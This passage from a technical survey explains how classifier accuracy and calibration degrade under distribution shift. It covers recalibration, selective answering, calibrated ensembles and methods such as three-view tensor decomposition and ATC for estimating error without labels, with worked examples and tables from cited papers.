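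Because the method searches for reversals, finding a small one would mean little. But randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult images alone do not explain the reversal. Salaudeen and colleagues also checked each subset on models not used to find it. They did not check whether the same kinds of patient would be affected elsewhere. The reversed subset was about 40% of the images for one hospital in the tumour task but only 6% for a dataset of sketches. In the preprint, they claim that the overall correlation is "often" a product of averaging, but in the published abstract they claim only that it "can be".

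### Vision-language models since CLIP

Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with vision-language models, which process both images and text, without training them on the tasks. The correlations on the reversed subsets were now positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. The models' training data may have included neither the original nor the shifted images, or it may have included both, since many of the datasets are public. In either case, the comparison no longer measures a shift from familiar to unfamiliar data. Developers who adopt such a model without knowing what it was trained on have the same problem, because they cannot say what p0 was.

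*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gives more direct evidence that misleading features remain a problem. It reports fine-tuning two models with web-scale pretraining, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on mixtures of ordinary images and images in which a common association fails. As the fine-tuning data covered more kinds of associations, both models became more accurate on test images involving associations absent from that data, which supports the case for breadth. But they also became less accurate on ordinary images, possibly because they had learned a new shortcut.

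Pretraining on web data had therefore left room for improvement on the kind of image that a broad dataset might be expected to cover. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may depend less on such associations. A higher average score would not establish that, because the X-ray models with the best averages did worse on most of the images.

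## Whether confidence learned on old data holds on new data

Recalibration makes a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on labelled data from the old distribution. On new data, the two can differ even if every input keeps the same label probabilities.

### How a calibrated forecast goes wrong

A three-input example from Kuleshov and Liang, which they used for another purpose, shows that a forecaster's calibration can depend on how common each input is. An event never happens for input 0, always happens for input 1 and happens half the time for input 2. A forecaster that returns 0.75 for both input 1 and input 2 is calibrated because those two inputs are equally common.

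Now suppose that input 2 grows to 90% of the pair. When the forecaster returns 0.75, the event is true only

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

of the time. The probability of the event given each input, p(y|x), never changed. If input 1 had grown to 90% of the pair instead, the figure would be 95%, so a shift can also make a forecaster underconfident.

In general, the true frequency behind a forecast of p on the new data is

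P\*(y = 1 | F(x) = p) = Σ p\*(x | F(x) = p) · p(y = 1 | x), summing over the inputs x with that forecast

Covariate shift changes how common each input is, but not the probability of a label given the input. It can therefore change the mix of inputs that share a forecast. Forecasts that were calibrated on the old data stay calibrated if all the inputs that share a forecast have the same true probability, or if the shift makes them all more or less common by the same factor. For example, if inputs 1 and 2 share a calibrated forecast of 0.75 and both become twice as common relative to input 0, the forecast is still right.

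A forecaster that returned the exact probabilities, 0, 1 and 0.5, would stay calibrated under any covariate shift among these inputs, but label shift would still break its calibration. The event is true half the time overall, and input 2 makes up a third of the true cases and a third of the false ones. Suppose the event becomes true 90% of the time, while the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. Then 0.9/3 of all cases have input 2 with the event true, and 0.1/3 have input 2 with the event false. The event is now true in 90% of the cases with input 2, but the forecaster still returns 0.5 for them.

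Calibration is an average over a population, so a forecaster calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. The risk is especially high when the forecaster gives many different inputs the same confidence. *CALIBER* raises the possibility of an extreme case, a language model that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Suppose such a model gets 95% of familiar questions right and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If two-thirds of the questions are familiar, a constant confidence of 80% is calibrated. If only a fifth are familiar, the model is right 59% of the time, but its stated confidence is still 80%.

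### Distorted photographs and scrambled advertising data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how much calibration neural networks lose as their inputs change. They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using 37 million records from the company Criteo, and shifted those data by replacing entries with random ones.

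They compared an unmodified network with several methods for improving its confidence, including these three:

- **Temperature scaling:** Divide the network's raw class scores by a constant T, chosen on held-out data from the old distribution, before turning them into probabilities. If one of two classes scores 3 units higher than the other, the confidence is 95%. With T = 2, the gap becomes 1.5 and the confidence 82%.
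- **Dropout:** Run the network many times with random parts switched off, and average the probabilities.
- **Ensemble:** Average the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.

The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, across the shifted versions of each test set. A quarter of those versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

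| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

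On the photographs, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew, with every method tested. Temperature scaling still improved calibration, cutting the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 by more than half. But its constant suits clean photographs, so it left the network far too confident when the distortion was strong. On the advertising data, it made calibration slightly worse overall.

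Ensembles performed best on badly distorted photographs, plausibly because separately trained networks agree on familiar inputs, where the training data constrain them all, and disagree elsewhere. Suppose five networks choose between classes A and B, each with 95% confidence. If all five choose A, their average confidence in A is 95%. If three choose A and two choose B, it is 59%. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network gave no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the ensemble's size alone.

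This protection depends on the networks disagreeing. If they all learned the same shortcut, such as judging a bird by its background, they would make the same mistake with the same confidence. The advertising results also suggest that ensembles are not a general solution. The ensemble had the best squared loss at most levels of shift, but its calibration error was slightly higher than the unmodified network's.

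Confidence was less reliable on inputs from classes that were absent in training. Most methods gave confident answers when a classifier of handwritten digits received images of letters. In another test, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

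Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on an original test set often predicts accuracy on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues found, however, that better calibration on the original test set did not usually carry over to shifted data, so the model that is best calibrated on old data may not be the best calibrated in use. None of the networks in this comparison is a current language model, so the sizes of their errors are a poor guide to those of a model released in 2026. The three-input argument applies to models of any size because it does not depend on how the forecaster works.

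### Reweighting the recalibration set

If developers have unlabelled inputs from deployment, they can recalibrate with importance weights, as they would reweight training data. In the three-input example, inputs 1 and 2 each make up half of the pair in the recalibration set, but 10% and 90% in deployment. Their weights relative to each other are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted frequency of the event is

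(0.2 × 1 + 1.8 × 0.5) / 2 = 55%

so the recalibrated forecaster returns 0.55, as it should.

Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed this idea for neural networks. They estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Errors in the weights then become errors in the confidence scores, and part of their derivation limits the damage. If L is the squared loss of a forecast, w the true weight and ŵ the estimated one, then

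E\*[L] ≤ E0[ŵL] + √( E0[L²] · E0[(w − ŵ)²] )

The first term is the weighted loss, which developers can measure on old data. The second is the penalty for inaccurate weights. Calibration error cannot exceed the squared loss, so the bound also applies to calibration error. If the weights are typically off by 0.5 and L has a root-mean-square value of 0.2, the penalty is 0.1, which would allow a typical gap of 32 percentage points between confidence and true frequency. The bound can guide training, but it gives little reassurance unless the weights are very accurate.

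Park and colleagues assume that p(y|x) is the same in the old and new data and that no importance weight exceeds a limit U. The second assumption fails if the new data contain a kind of input that never occurred in the old data. To avoid this, they also train the network to convert inputs into features that look alike for old and new data. They report that the combined method outperformed existing ones under covariate shift.

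Making the old and new features look alike can hide a shift that the forecaster needs to correct for. In the three-input example, if the network gave inputs 1 and 2 identical features, the features would no longer distinguish the old data from the new. The estimated weights would all be 1, and the forecaster would again forecast 0.75, although the event is now true only 55% of the time. Covariate shift would still hold for the inputs, but the probability of the event given the features would have changed.

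### Guarantees for any single distribution

Some recalibration methods come with guarantees called "distribution-free", but these do not cover a shift between old and new data. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) define the term to mean that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is within ε of the true frequency among all inputs that receive it. This must hold for every distribution P, provided that the recalibration examples and the later inputs all come independently from the same P.

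Gupta and colleagues prove that even this is impossible for some common methods. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which passes scores through an S-shaped curve, both produce a continuous range of forecasts, so hardly any two patients get exactly the same one. In one hypothetical hospital, each patient's outcome is a fair coin flip. In another, the patient's record determines the outcome by a rule too complicated to detect, and half the patients have each outcome. If no forecast repeats, no one can tell the hospitals apart from a finite set of records. Yet the true frequency behind a forecast is 50% in the first hospital and either 0% or 100% in the second, so any guarantee that covers both is too loose to be useful.

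Sorting scores into a fixed number of bins and returning one frequency per bin solves this problem. In both hospitals, about half the patients in a large bin have the outcome. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency in a bin with 100 recalibration examples is within about 12 percentage points of the true one with 90% probability. With 1,000 examples, the margin falls to about 4 points.

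If one bin holds inputs 1 and 2 from the earlier example, 1,000 old examples give a range of roughly 71% to 79%. After the shift, the true frequency is 55%. More old data would only narrow the range around the wrong number. Wider bins provide more examples for each estimate but mix inputs that a shift can affect differently.

Gupta and colleagues also extend their results to covariate shift, so p(y|x) must still stay the same.

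### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

If operators learn the true outcome soon after each forecast, they can keep correcting the forecaster without knowing what kind of shift has happened. Kuleshov and Stefano Ermon took this approach in 2017, dropping the assumption that all the data come from one distribution. Park and colleagues point out that the approach requires labels from the new data.

A simple recalibration method keeps a running count of how often the event occurs at each forecast value. Suppose the event was true in 750 of the first 1,000 cases with a forecast of 0.75, and then the true frequency drops to 55%. After 200 more cases, the running figure is still about 72%, because most of the cases counted are old. Using only the latest 200 cases would give about 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Counting fewer past cases lets the method respond faster but makes every forecast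 noisier, including those for inputs that haven't shifted.

Correcting forecasts is harder if they affect the outcomes. Suppose doctors prevent a complication whenever its forecast risk is 50% or more, and it always occurs otherwise. Forecasts below 50% are then always too low and the others always too high, so no forecaster can be calibrated if its forecasts are predictable. In theory, a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between neighbouring values such as 49% and 51%, provided that the outcome does not depend on the random choice. In this example the outcome does depend on that choice, because doctors see the forecast before they act.

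Even where online recalibration works, it guarantees only that confidence matches observed frequencies over the long run. Confidence can still be badly wrong just after a shift, when people may rely on it most.

### Declining to answer

A system can decide which questions to answer using only a score that ranks its right answers above its wrong ones and a cut-off below which it abstains. Kamath, Jia and Liang tested whether such a ranking holds when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020).

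Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in short accompanying passages. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, with passages from sources such as news articles and web snippets. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, 40% to 48% on four of the other datasets and 18% on the fifth. Refusing every question from the other datasets would have lost many correct answers.

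The model was less confident on unfamiliar questions, but still too confident. When it gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If equal numbers of both kinds received that score, 62.5% of the answers would be right, so a calibration check on the mixture would show almost no error. A single confidence cut-off would still have the model answer too many of the unfamiliar questions.

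Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether BERT's answer was correct, much as in Kuleshov and Liang's recalibration procedure. Its features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. The important change was to train it on 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets as well as 1,600 from SQuAD. The researchers then tested it on a different dataset. The table gives the share of questions each system could answer at a fixed accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of datasets.

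| Basis for abstaining | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's own probability, after also training BERT on the other dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

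BERT got about 60% of the mixed questions right. A system that could perfectly identify those correct answers could give them all and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, answering 60/0.8, or 75%, of the questions at 80% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the best method in the table answered less than half as many questions as such a system could. Running BERT 30 times with dropout and adding the results to the features raised the share of questions answered to 60.0% at 80% accuracy and 35.0% at 90% accuracy.

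The examples of shift helped more when used to train the second model than when used to train BERT itself. Still, the second model achieved about two-thirds of its gain at 80% accuracy without any shifted data. Much of the gain depended on passage length, and leaving that feature out lowered the share of questions answered from 56.1% to 51.7%. Long passages contain more possible wrong answers, but their length also helps identify the dataset, which is useful only if the next shift resembles the last. The second model improved most when the two datasets had similar passages, and no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

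When the test questions all came from SQuAD, or all from elsewhere, the second model had almost no advantage. BERT's probabilities ranked questions within each kind fairly well but were less reliable when compared across kinds. Operators who can tell the two kinds apart could use a separate cut-off for each, but they would need some labelled examples of the unfamiliar kind to set its cut-off.

Some of the answers scored as wrong were acceptable. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 answers that the system gave confidently but the scoring counted as wrong. Of these, 62 were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the expected answer in where they began or ended.

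### Answering only when every model agrees

An ensemble of ten networks compares the predictions of only ten of the many models that fit the training data. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) uses a much simpler kind of model and compares all those that fit. The system translates a question into a formal query and answers only if every translation rule consistent with the training examples gives the same result.

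Suppose a system has seen translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". These examples don't show whether the idea of area comes from the word "area" or the word "of". But the system can still translate "area of Ohio" by taking the translation of "area of Iowa", subtracting that of "cities in Iowa" and adding that of "cities in Ohio". Every rule consistent with the examples must give this result, so the system answers. If a phrase contains a word that appeared in none of the examples, consistent rules give different translations, so the system outputs "don't know".

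There can be infinitely many consistent rules, but Khani and colleagues prove that checking two is enough. If any of the rules disagree about a question, two chosen at random in a suitable way will disagree about it with probability 1.

The guarantee does not depend on how often each question occurs, so covariate shift cannot break it and can only make the system abstain more often. This is an advantage over calibration, which holds on average over one population. But the guarantee requires a strong assumption that some rule in the family is correct. If "large" referred to population in every training question, all the consistent rules might translate "large lake" in the same wrong way.

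The GeoQuery questions about US geography did not fully satisfy the assumption, but every answer the system gave was still correct. It produced the full query for 59% of the questions. The system can also allow for a limited number of wrong training labels, but it then abstains more often.

It is hard to see how to apply this to large neural networks. So many networks fit the same training data that some would probably disagree about almost any new input, and a system that required all of them to agree would hardly ever answer.

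### Combining models calibrated on old data

Confidence scores that are wrong on new data can still help to decide which of two models to trust. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), Kumar, Ma and colleagues, including Liang, combined an ordinary model with a robust model, trained to ignore misleading features. The ordinary model is usually more accurate on old data and the robust one on shifted data. They used temperature scaling on old data alone to match each model's average confidence to its accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities. The table gives average accuracy over eleven natural shifts.

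| Model | Old distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble was more accurate than either model on both kinds of data. It also beat earlier methods based on self-training, which need extra unlabelled data.

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a simplified case in which the classes are equally common and the two models make independent use of the evidence. If both are calibrated, Bayes' rule gives

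P(y | both models) ∝ p_ordinary(y) · p_robust(y)

With two classes, if one model gives a class 90% and the other gives it 40%, the combined probability is (0.9 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or 86%. No other way of combining the two outputs has a lower error rate on the old data. The researchers averaged the probabilities instead because this was somewhat more reliable on shifted data.

The result depends on how the shift affects the misleading feature. The following invented figures are the probabilities each model assigns to the correct class out of two.

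| Misleading feature | Ordinary model | Robust model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the correct class | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Gives no information | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Points to the wrong class | 10% | 70% | 40% |

When the feature gives no information, the ordinary model has low confidence and the robust model determines the answer. In one of the natural shifts from BREEDS, for example, a model that learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears may rely on a sloth bear's shaggy mane, which brown bears and polar bears don't have. When the feature points to the wrong class, the ordinary model is confidently wrong and can outvote the robust one. In theory, the ensemble's accuracy then lies between those of the two models. As the analysis predicts, the ensemble did not do as well on three artificial shifts of this kind.

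Calibration matters because an overconfident model has too much influence on the average. Suppose a weak trace of the misleading feature remains, and a calibrated ordinary model gives the correct class a probability of 40%. If the robust model gives it 70%, the average is 55% and the combined prediction is correct. An overconfident ordinary model might give it only 5%, lowering the average to 37.5%.

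The ensemble can improve accuracy even if its two models don't stay calibrated. Kumar and colleagues report that both were usually very miscalibrated on shifted data, but their confidence can still be compared fairly if they are overconfident to a similar degree. Users may not be able to trust the probabilities the ensemble gives, even when its accuracy improves.

Developers can't tell from old data whether a misleading feature will become uninformative or start to predict the wrong answer. The feature's absence can also mislead. For example, the collapsed-lung model that relied on chest tubes could treat a missing tube as evidence of a healthy lung. Averaging its predictions with those of a better model could then make the diagnosis worse.

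## Whether error on new data can be estimated without labels

Users who can't trust a classifier's confidence in a single answer may still want to know how often it is wrong overall. Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating this error rate from unlabelled inputs. It could let developers withdraw a failing diagnostic model before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis. Some methods are accurate to within one or two percentage points on common benchmarks, but they all rely on assumptions that unlabelled inputs cannot fully confirm.

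### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate at telling cats from dogs. If every "cat" label became "dog" and every "dog" label became "cat", as in the earlier example, it would be 6% accurate on the same photographs. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels must give the same number in both cases, so its estimate will be off by at least 44 percentage points in one of them.

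Labels rarely reverse completely, but milder ambiguities are common. In the earlier pneumonia example, a program that called every patient healthy would have an error rate of 5% under label shift and 0.16% under covariate shift, even though the cough records are the same in both cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, study how to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs. They prove that developers can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy this way only if their assumptions about the shift exactly determine p\*(y|x), the probability of each label given a new input. Knowing these probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. It follows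 that no single method can work for every kind of shift.

### Three classifiers with independent errors

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, found an assumption that can hold even when p\* is nothing like p0. For example, suppose three classifiers choose between two classes, their errors are independent, and each is equally likely to err on either class. On new, unlabelled inputs, classifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%.

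Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Let b = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. Substituting this gives 2 × agreement − 1 = b₁b₂, so the three agreement rates become

b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, then b₂ is 0.6 and b₃ is 0.4, and the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, all three signs flip and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Knowing that the classifiers are better than chance rules out the second solution.

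Two classifiers would not be enough. An agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it also fits 98% and 75%.

The estimate needs more data than a direct test would. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the 90% estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which a developer could match with about 145 labelled inputs. The estimate is still worth using if unlabelled inputs are free and each label takes a doctor's time.

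The estimate can be badly wrong if the classifiers share mistakes. Suppose all three are wrong together on 25% of inputs, and each is wrong alone on another 5%. Each is then 70% accurate, but any two agree 90% of the time, so the equations give an accuracy of about 95%. A fourth classifier would provide a partial check, because there would be six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. But if all four shared mistakes to the same degree, every pair would still agree 90% of the time and the equations would still be consistent.

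### One model with three views

Steinhardt and Liang extend this reasoning to a single model whose input x splits into three parts, or views: x₁, x₂ and x₃. Their three-view assumption has two conditions. The first is that under p\* the views are independent given the label. Once we know that a patient has pneumonia, for example, the X-ray must give no further information about the blood test. The other condition is that the loss separates into one term per view:

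L(θ; x, y) = A(θ; x) − f₁(θ; x₁, y) − f₂(θ; x₂, y) − f₃(θ; x₃, y)

A does not depend on the label. Three neural networks can satisfy this condition if each scores every class from one view and the model adds up the scores before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the totals are 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia. For the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, A = log(e⁴ + e¹) = 4.05. The loss is 4.05 − 4 = 0.05 if the patient has pneumonia and 4.05 − 1 = 3.05 otherwise, so only the subtracted score depends on the unknown label.

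Earlier researchers, starting with Dawid and Skene in 1979, mostly estimated error rates, which depend on a finite number of possible answers. The log loss depends on continuous scores, and fully describing their distribution could take infinitely many parameters. Steinhardt and Liang use only certain averages of the scores, known as moments, so they don't need to assume a particular shape for the distribution.

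With k classes, each view has a k × k conditional risk matrix M_v. Its entry in row i and column j is the average score that view v gives to class i when the true class is j:

(M_v)ᵢⱼ = E[f_v(θ; x_v, i) | y = j]

If the score is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, this is a confusion matrix. Let πⱼ be the share of class j in the new data. The expected loss, or risk, is then

R(θ) = E[A(θ; x)] − Σ πⱼ [(M₁)ⱼⱼ + (M₂)ⱼⱼ + (M₃)ⱼⱼ], summing over the classes j

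Developers can average A over unlabelled inputs, so only the matrices and the class shares are missing. Let h_v be the list of k scores from view v. Because the views are independent within each class, the average of a product of scores equals the product of their averages there. This gives three kinds of moment equation:

- E[h₁] = M₁π
- E[h₁h₂ᵀ] = M₁ diag(π) M₂ᵀ
- E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃] has entries Σ πⱼ (M₁)ₐⱼ (M₂)ᵦⱼ (M₃)꜀ⱼ, summing over j

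The equations for single views and pairs hold for the other views too. Developers can estimate every left-hand side from unlabelled inputs. The last left-hand side is a k × k × k table of numbers, called a tensor, and recovering the matrices from it is called tensor decomposition.

With perfect data, ordinary matrix algebra is enough. Take the slice T꜀ of the tensor that contains view 3's scores for class c, and let P be the matrix for views 1 and 2. If the matrices are invertible,

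T꜀P⁻¹ = M₁D꜀M₁⁻¹

where D꜀ is a diagonal matrix containing row c of M₃. The eigenvalues of T꜀P⁻¹ are therefore row c of M₃. All the slices share the same eigenvectors, which makes it possible to match up the eigenvalues that belong to the same class. Doing this for every c gives M₃. The equation E[h₃] = M₃π then gives the class shares, and the equations for pairs give M₁ and M₂.

Averages computed from real data contain sampling noise, so researchers use algorithms designed to tolerate it. Steinhardt and Liang cite several, including one from Kuleshov, Chaganty and Liang's 2015 paper *Tensor Factorization via Matrix Factorization*. In their own experiments, Steinhardt and Liang used another, the tensor power method.

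The equations do not determine which class is which, the same ambiguity as in the mirror image of the three accuracies. Steinhardt and Liang choose the assignment of classes that gives the lowest risk, and call that risk the optimistic risk. It equals the true risk if, within each class, the correct label still has the lowest loss on average. If a shift made a two-class model wrong 90% of the time, the optimistic estimate would be an error rate of 10%.

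### How much unlabelled data the method needs

The main theorem of Steinhardt and Liang assumes only that the three-view assumption holds under p\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then estimates the matrices and the class shares to within ε, apart from the order of the classes, using

m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) · log(2/δ)/ε²

unlabelled inputs, where "poly" stands for some polynomial. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, as it does in an ordinary opinion poll. The other terms describe what makes a problem hard:

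- **k** is the number of classes. In practice the data needed grew roughly with its cube, so doubling the number of classes would take about eight times as much.
- **π_min** is the share of the rarest class. If it is 0.1%, even 10,000 inputs contain only about ten examples of that class.
- **τ** is the average of the squared scores, summed over views and classes. Larger and more variable scores take more data to average.
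- **λ** is the smallest singular value of the three matrices. It is close to zero if some view barely distinguishes between two classes.

The three classifiers show why λ matters. Suppose classifier 3 were only 52% accurate. It would agree with classifier 2 on 51.2% of inputs, compared with 50% for a coin. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of an agreement rate is 1.6 points, so this 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The calculation divides by this difference, so its estimates of the other classifiers' accuracies would be unreliable too.

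The number of inputs does not depend on how many parameters the model has or how its developers trained it. The model can also be a poor approximation of the true distribution. In principle, the method can handle a shift so large that the model's answers are nearly worthless, because it only has to show that the loss is high.

Steinhardt and Liang also relax the independence assumption. There may be several ways to write a 4, for example, and a writer's style affects every part of the digit. The views then need to be independent only within each style, provided that the scores can be extended to tell the styles apart. The method also works for hidden Markov models, which label sequences. For a letter in the middle of a word, the three views are the images of that letter and of the letters before and after it. Developers can therefore estimate the loss without labels for the kind of structured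 output that Kuleshov and Liang recalibrated.

### Digits built to satisfy the assumption

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make each image, they picked a digit, drew three random images of it and took every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. They then scaled each pixel's brightness by a factor that depended on its distance from the centre and on a distortion strength a.

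They trained a model on 10,000 images at strength a = 0 and estimated its loss on 10,000 unlabelled images at strengths up to 10. The estimates were accurate, and slightly more so when they adjusted the solution from tensor decomposition to fit the moment equations more closely.

They compared the estimates with two simpler ones. The first, the validation loss at a = 0, is correct if the data have not shifted. The second, predictive entropy, equals the expected loss if the model's probabilities are calibrated, but it is far too low if the model is overconfident. For example, a model that gives each of its answers a probability of 90% has a predictive entropy of 0.33, but if only half those answers are right, its true log loss is 1.20. Entropy-based estimates therefore fail in the cases described in the previous section, where confidence is no longer reliable after the shift. The moment equations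 do not require calibrated scores.

Steinhardt and Liang then retrained the model to minimise the estimated loss on the new images. The retrained model did worse than the original at low distortion, but it was much more robust at high distortion, where it performed about as well as a model trained on labelled images from the new distribution. Starting from only 300 labelled images also generally worked, but the results varied more.

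These experiments show that the method works when its assumption is true, but natural images rarely satisfy it. A thick pen thickens every part of a digit, and a very ill patient may have both a worse X-ray and a worse blood test than other patients with the same diagnosis. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They left open whether the method could still work if the views were somewhat dependent, and whether two independent views could at least give an upper limit on the loss.

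### A promise that users can check

Steinhardt also co-wrote the research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which explains why such an assumption might be worth making. They compare machine learning with ordinary software, in which a component has a contract guaranteeing that if its input meets certain conditions, its output will meet certain others. A sorting function, for example, is guaranteed to put any list of numbers in order, and a programmer can check that the input is a list of numbers.

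The implicit contract of most classifiers is that they will perform well if the training and deployment distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues call this contract "extremely brittle" because the condition is rarely met and hard to check. For example, a hospital cannot tell from a patient's record whether it came from the same distribution as the training data. The researchers wanted contracts with weaker conditions that are easier to reason about, requiring the two distributions to match only in specified ways.

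Steinhardt and Liang present their theorem as a contract. If the three-view assumption holds, the estimated error is close to the true error, however much the training data differ from the new data. The theorem guarantees only the estimate, so a hospital could still receive a bad classifier, but it would know that the classifier was bad.

Whether this assumption is easier to check depends on the application. Engineers who install three sensors based on different physical principles may have good reason to expect independent errors, but developers who cut one photograph into three pieces do not. Amodei and colleagues argue that assumptions about how the inputs are generated are typically easier to test than covariate shift, because they have consequences for the inputs themselves. The example of four classifiers with shared mistakes shows that passing such a test does not prove the assumption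 true.

### Counting the confident answers

Later methods replaced independence with regularities that researchers had observed in neural networks. Garg and colleagues proposed one of the simplest, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled data from the old distribution.
2. Find the confidence threshold for which the share of old inputs above it equals that accuracy.
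3. Report the share of new inputs above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

If a model is 90% accurate on old data and 90% of its answers there have confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of its answers on new data are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The confidence scores need not be calibrated, but the number of answers below the threshold must still match the number of errors on the new data.

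Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods. One uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. Another trains the same network twice with different randomness and uses how often the two copies disagree as the estimate of the error rate. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on old data. The ATC column uses a version that replaces confidence with negative entropy, which also depends on the probabilities of the other classes.

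| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| BREEDS animals, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| BREEDS objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| BREEDS objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

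ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its usefulness varied widely. For a model with 70% accuracy, a developer would need about 2,000 labelled examples to match an average error of 0.8 points, but only about ten to match ATC's average error of 11.4 points on the new animal subtypes.

Labelled examples of earlier shifts did not solve this problem. Garg and colleagues adjusted an estimator based on changes in average confidence, using labelled, shifted images of the familiar animal subtypes. The adjustment lowered the estimator's average error on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still worse than unadjusted ATC.

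They also prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model where the only change is how often a misleading feature points to the correct class. In the same model, ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks. More generally, ATC counts every confident answer as correct. If a new class appears and the classifier confidently assigns its members to an old one, the estimate can stay the same while accuracy falls.

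### Agreement along a line

Developers need labels from the shifted data to use the line that Miller and colleagues found between original and shifted accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate that line without those labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed with each other on the original data, and how often they agreed on the shifted data. When the accuracies fell on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

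Developers can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates, check how well it fits, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data. The table gives the fits on the probit scale.

| Shifted data | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
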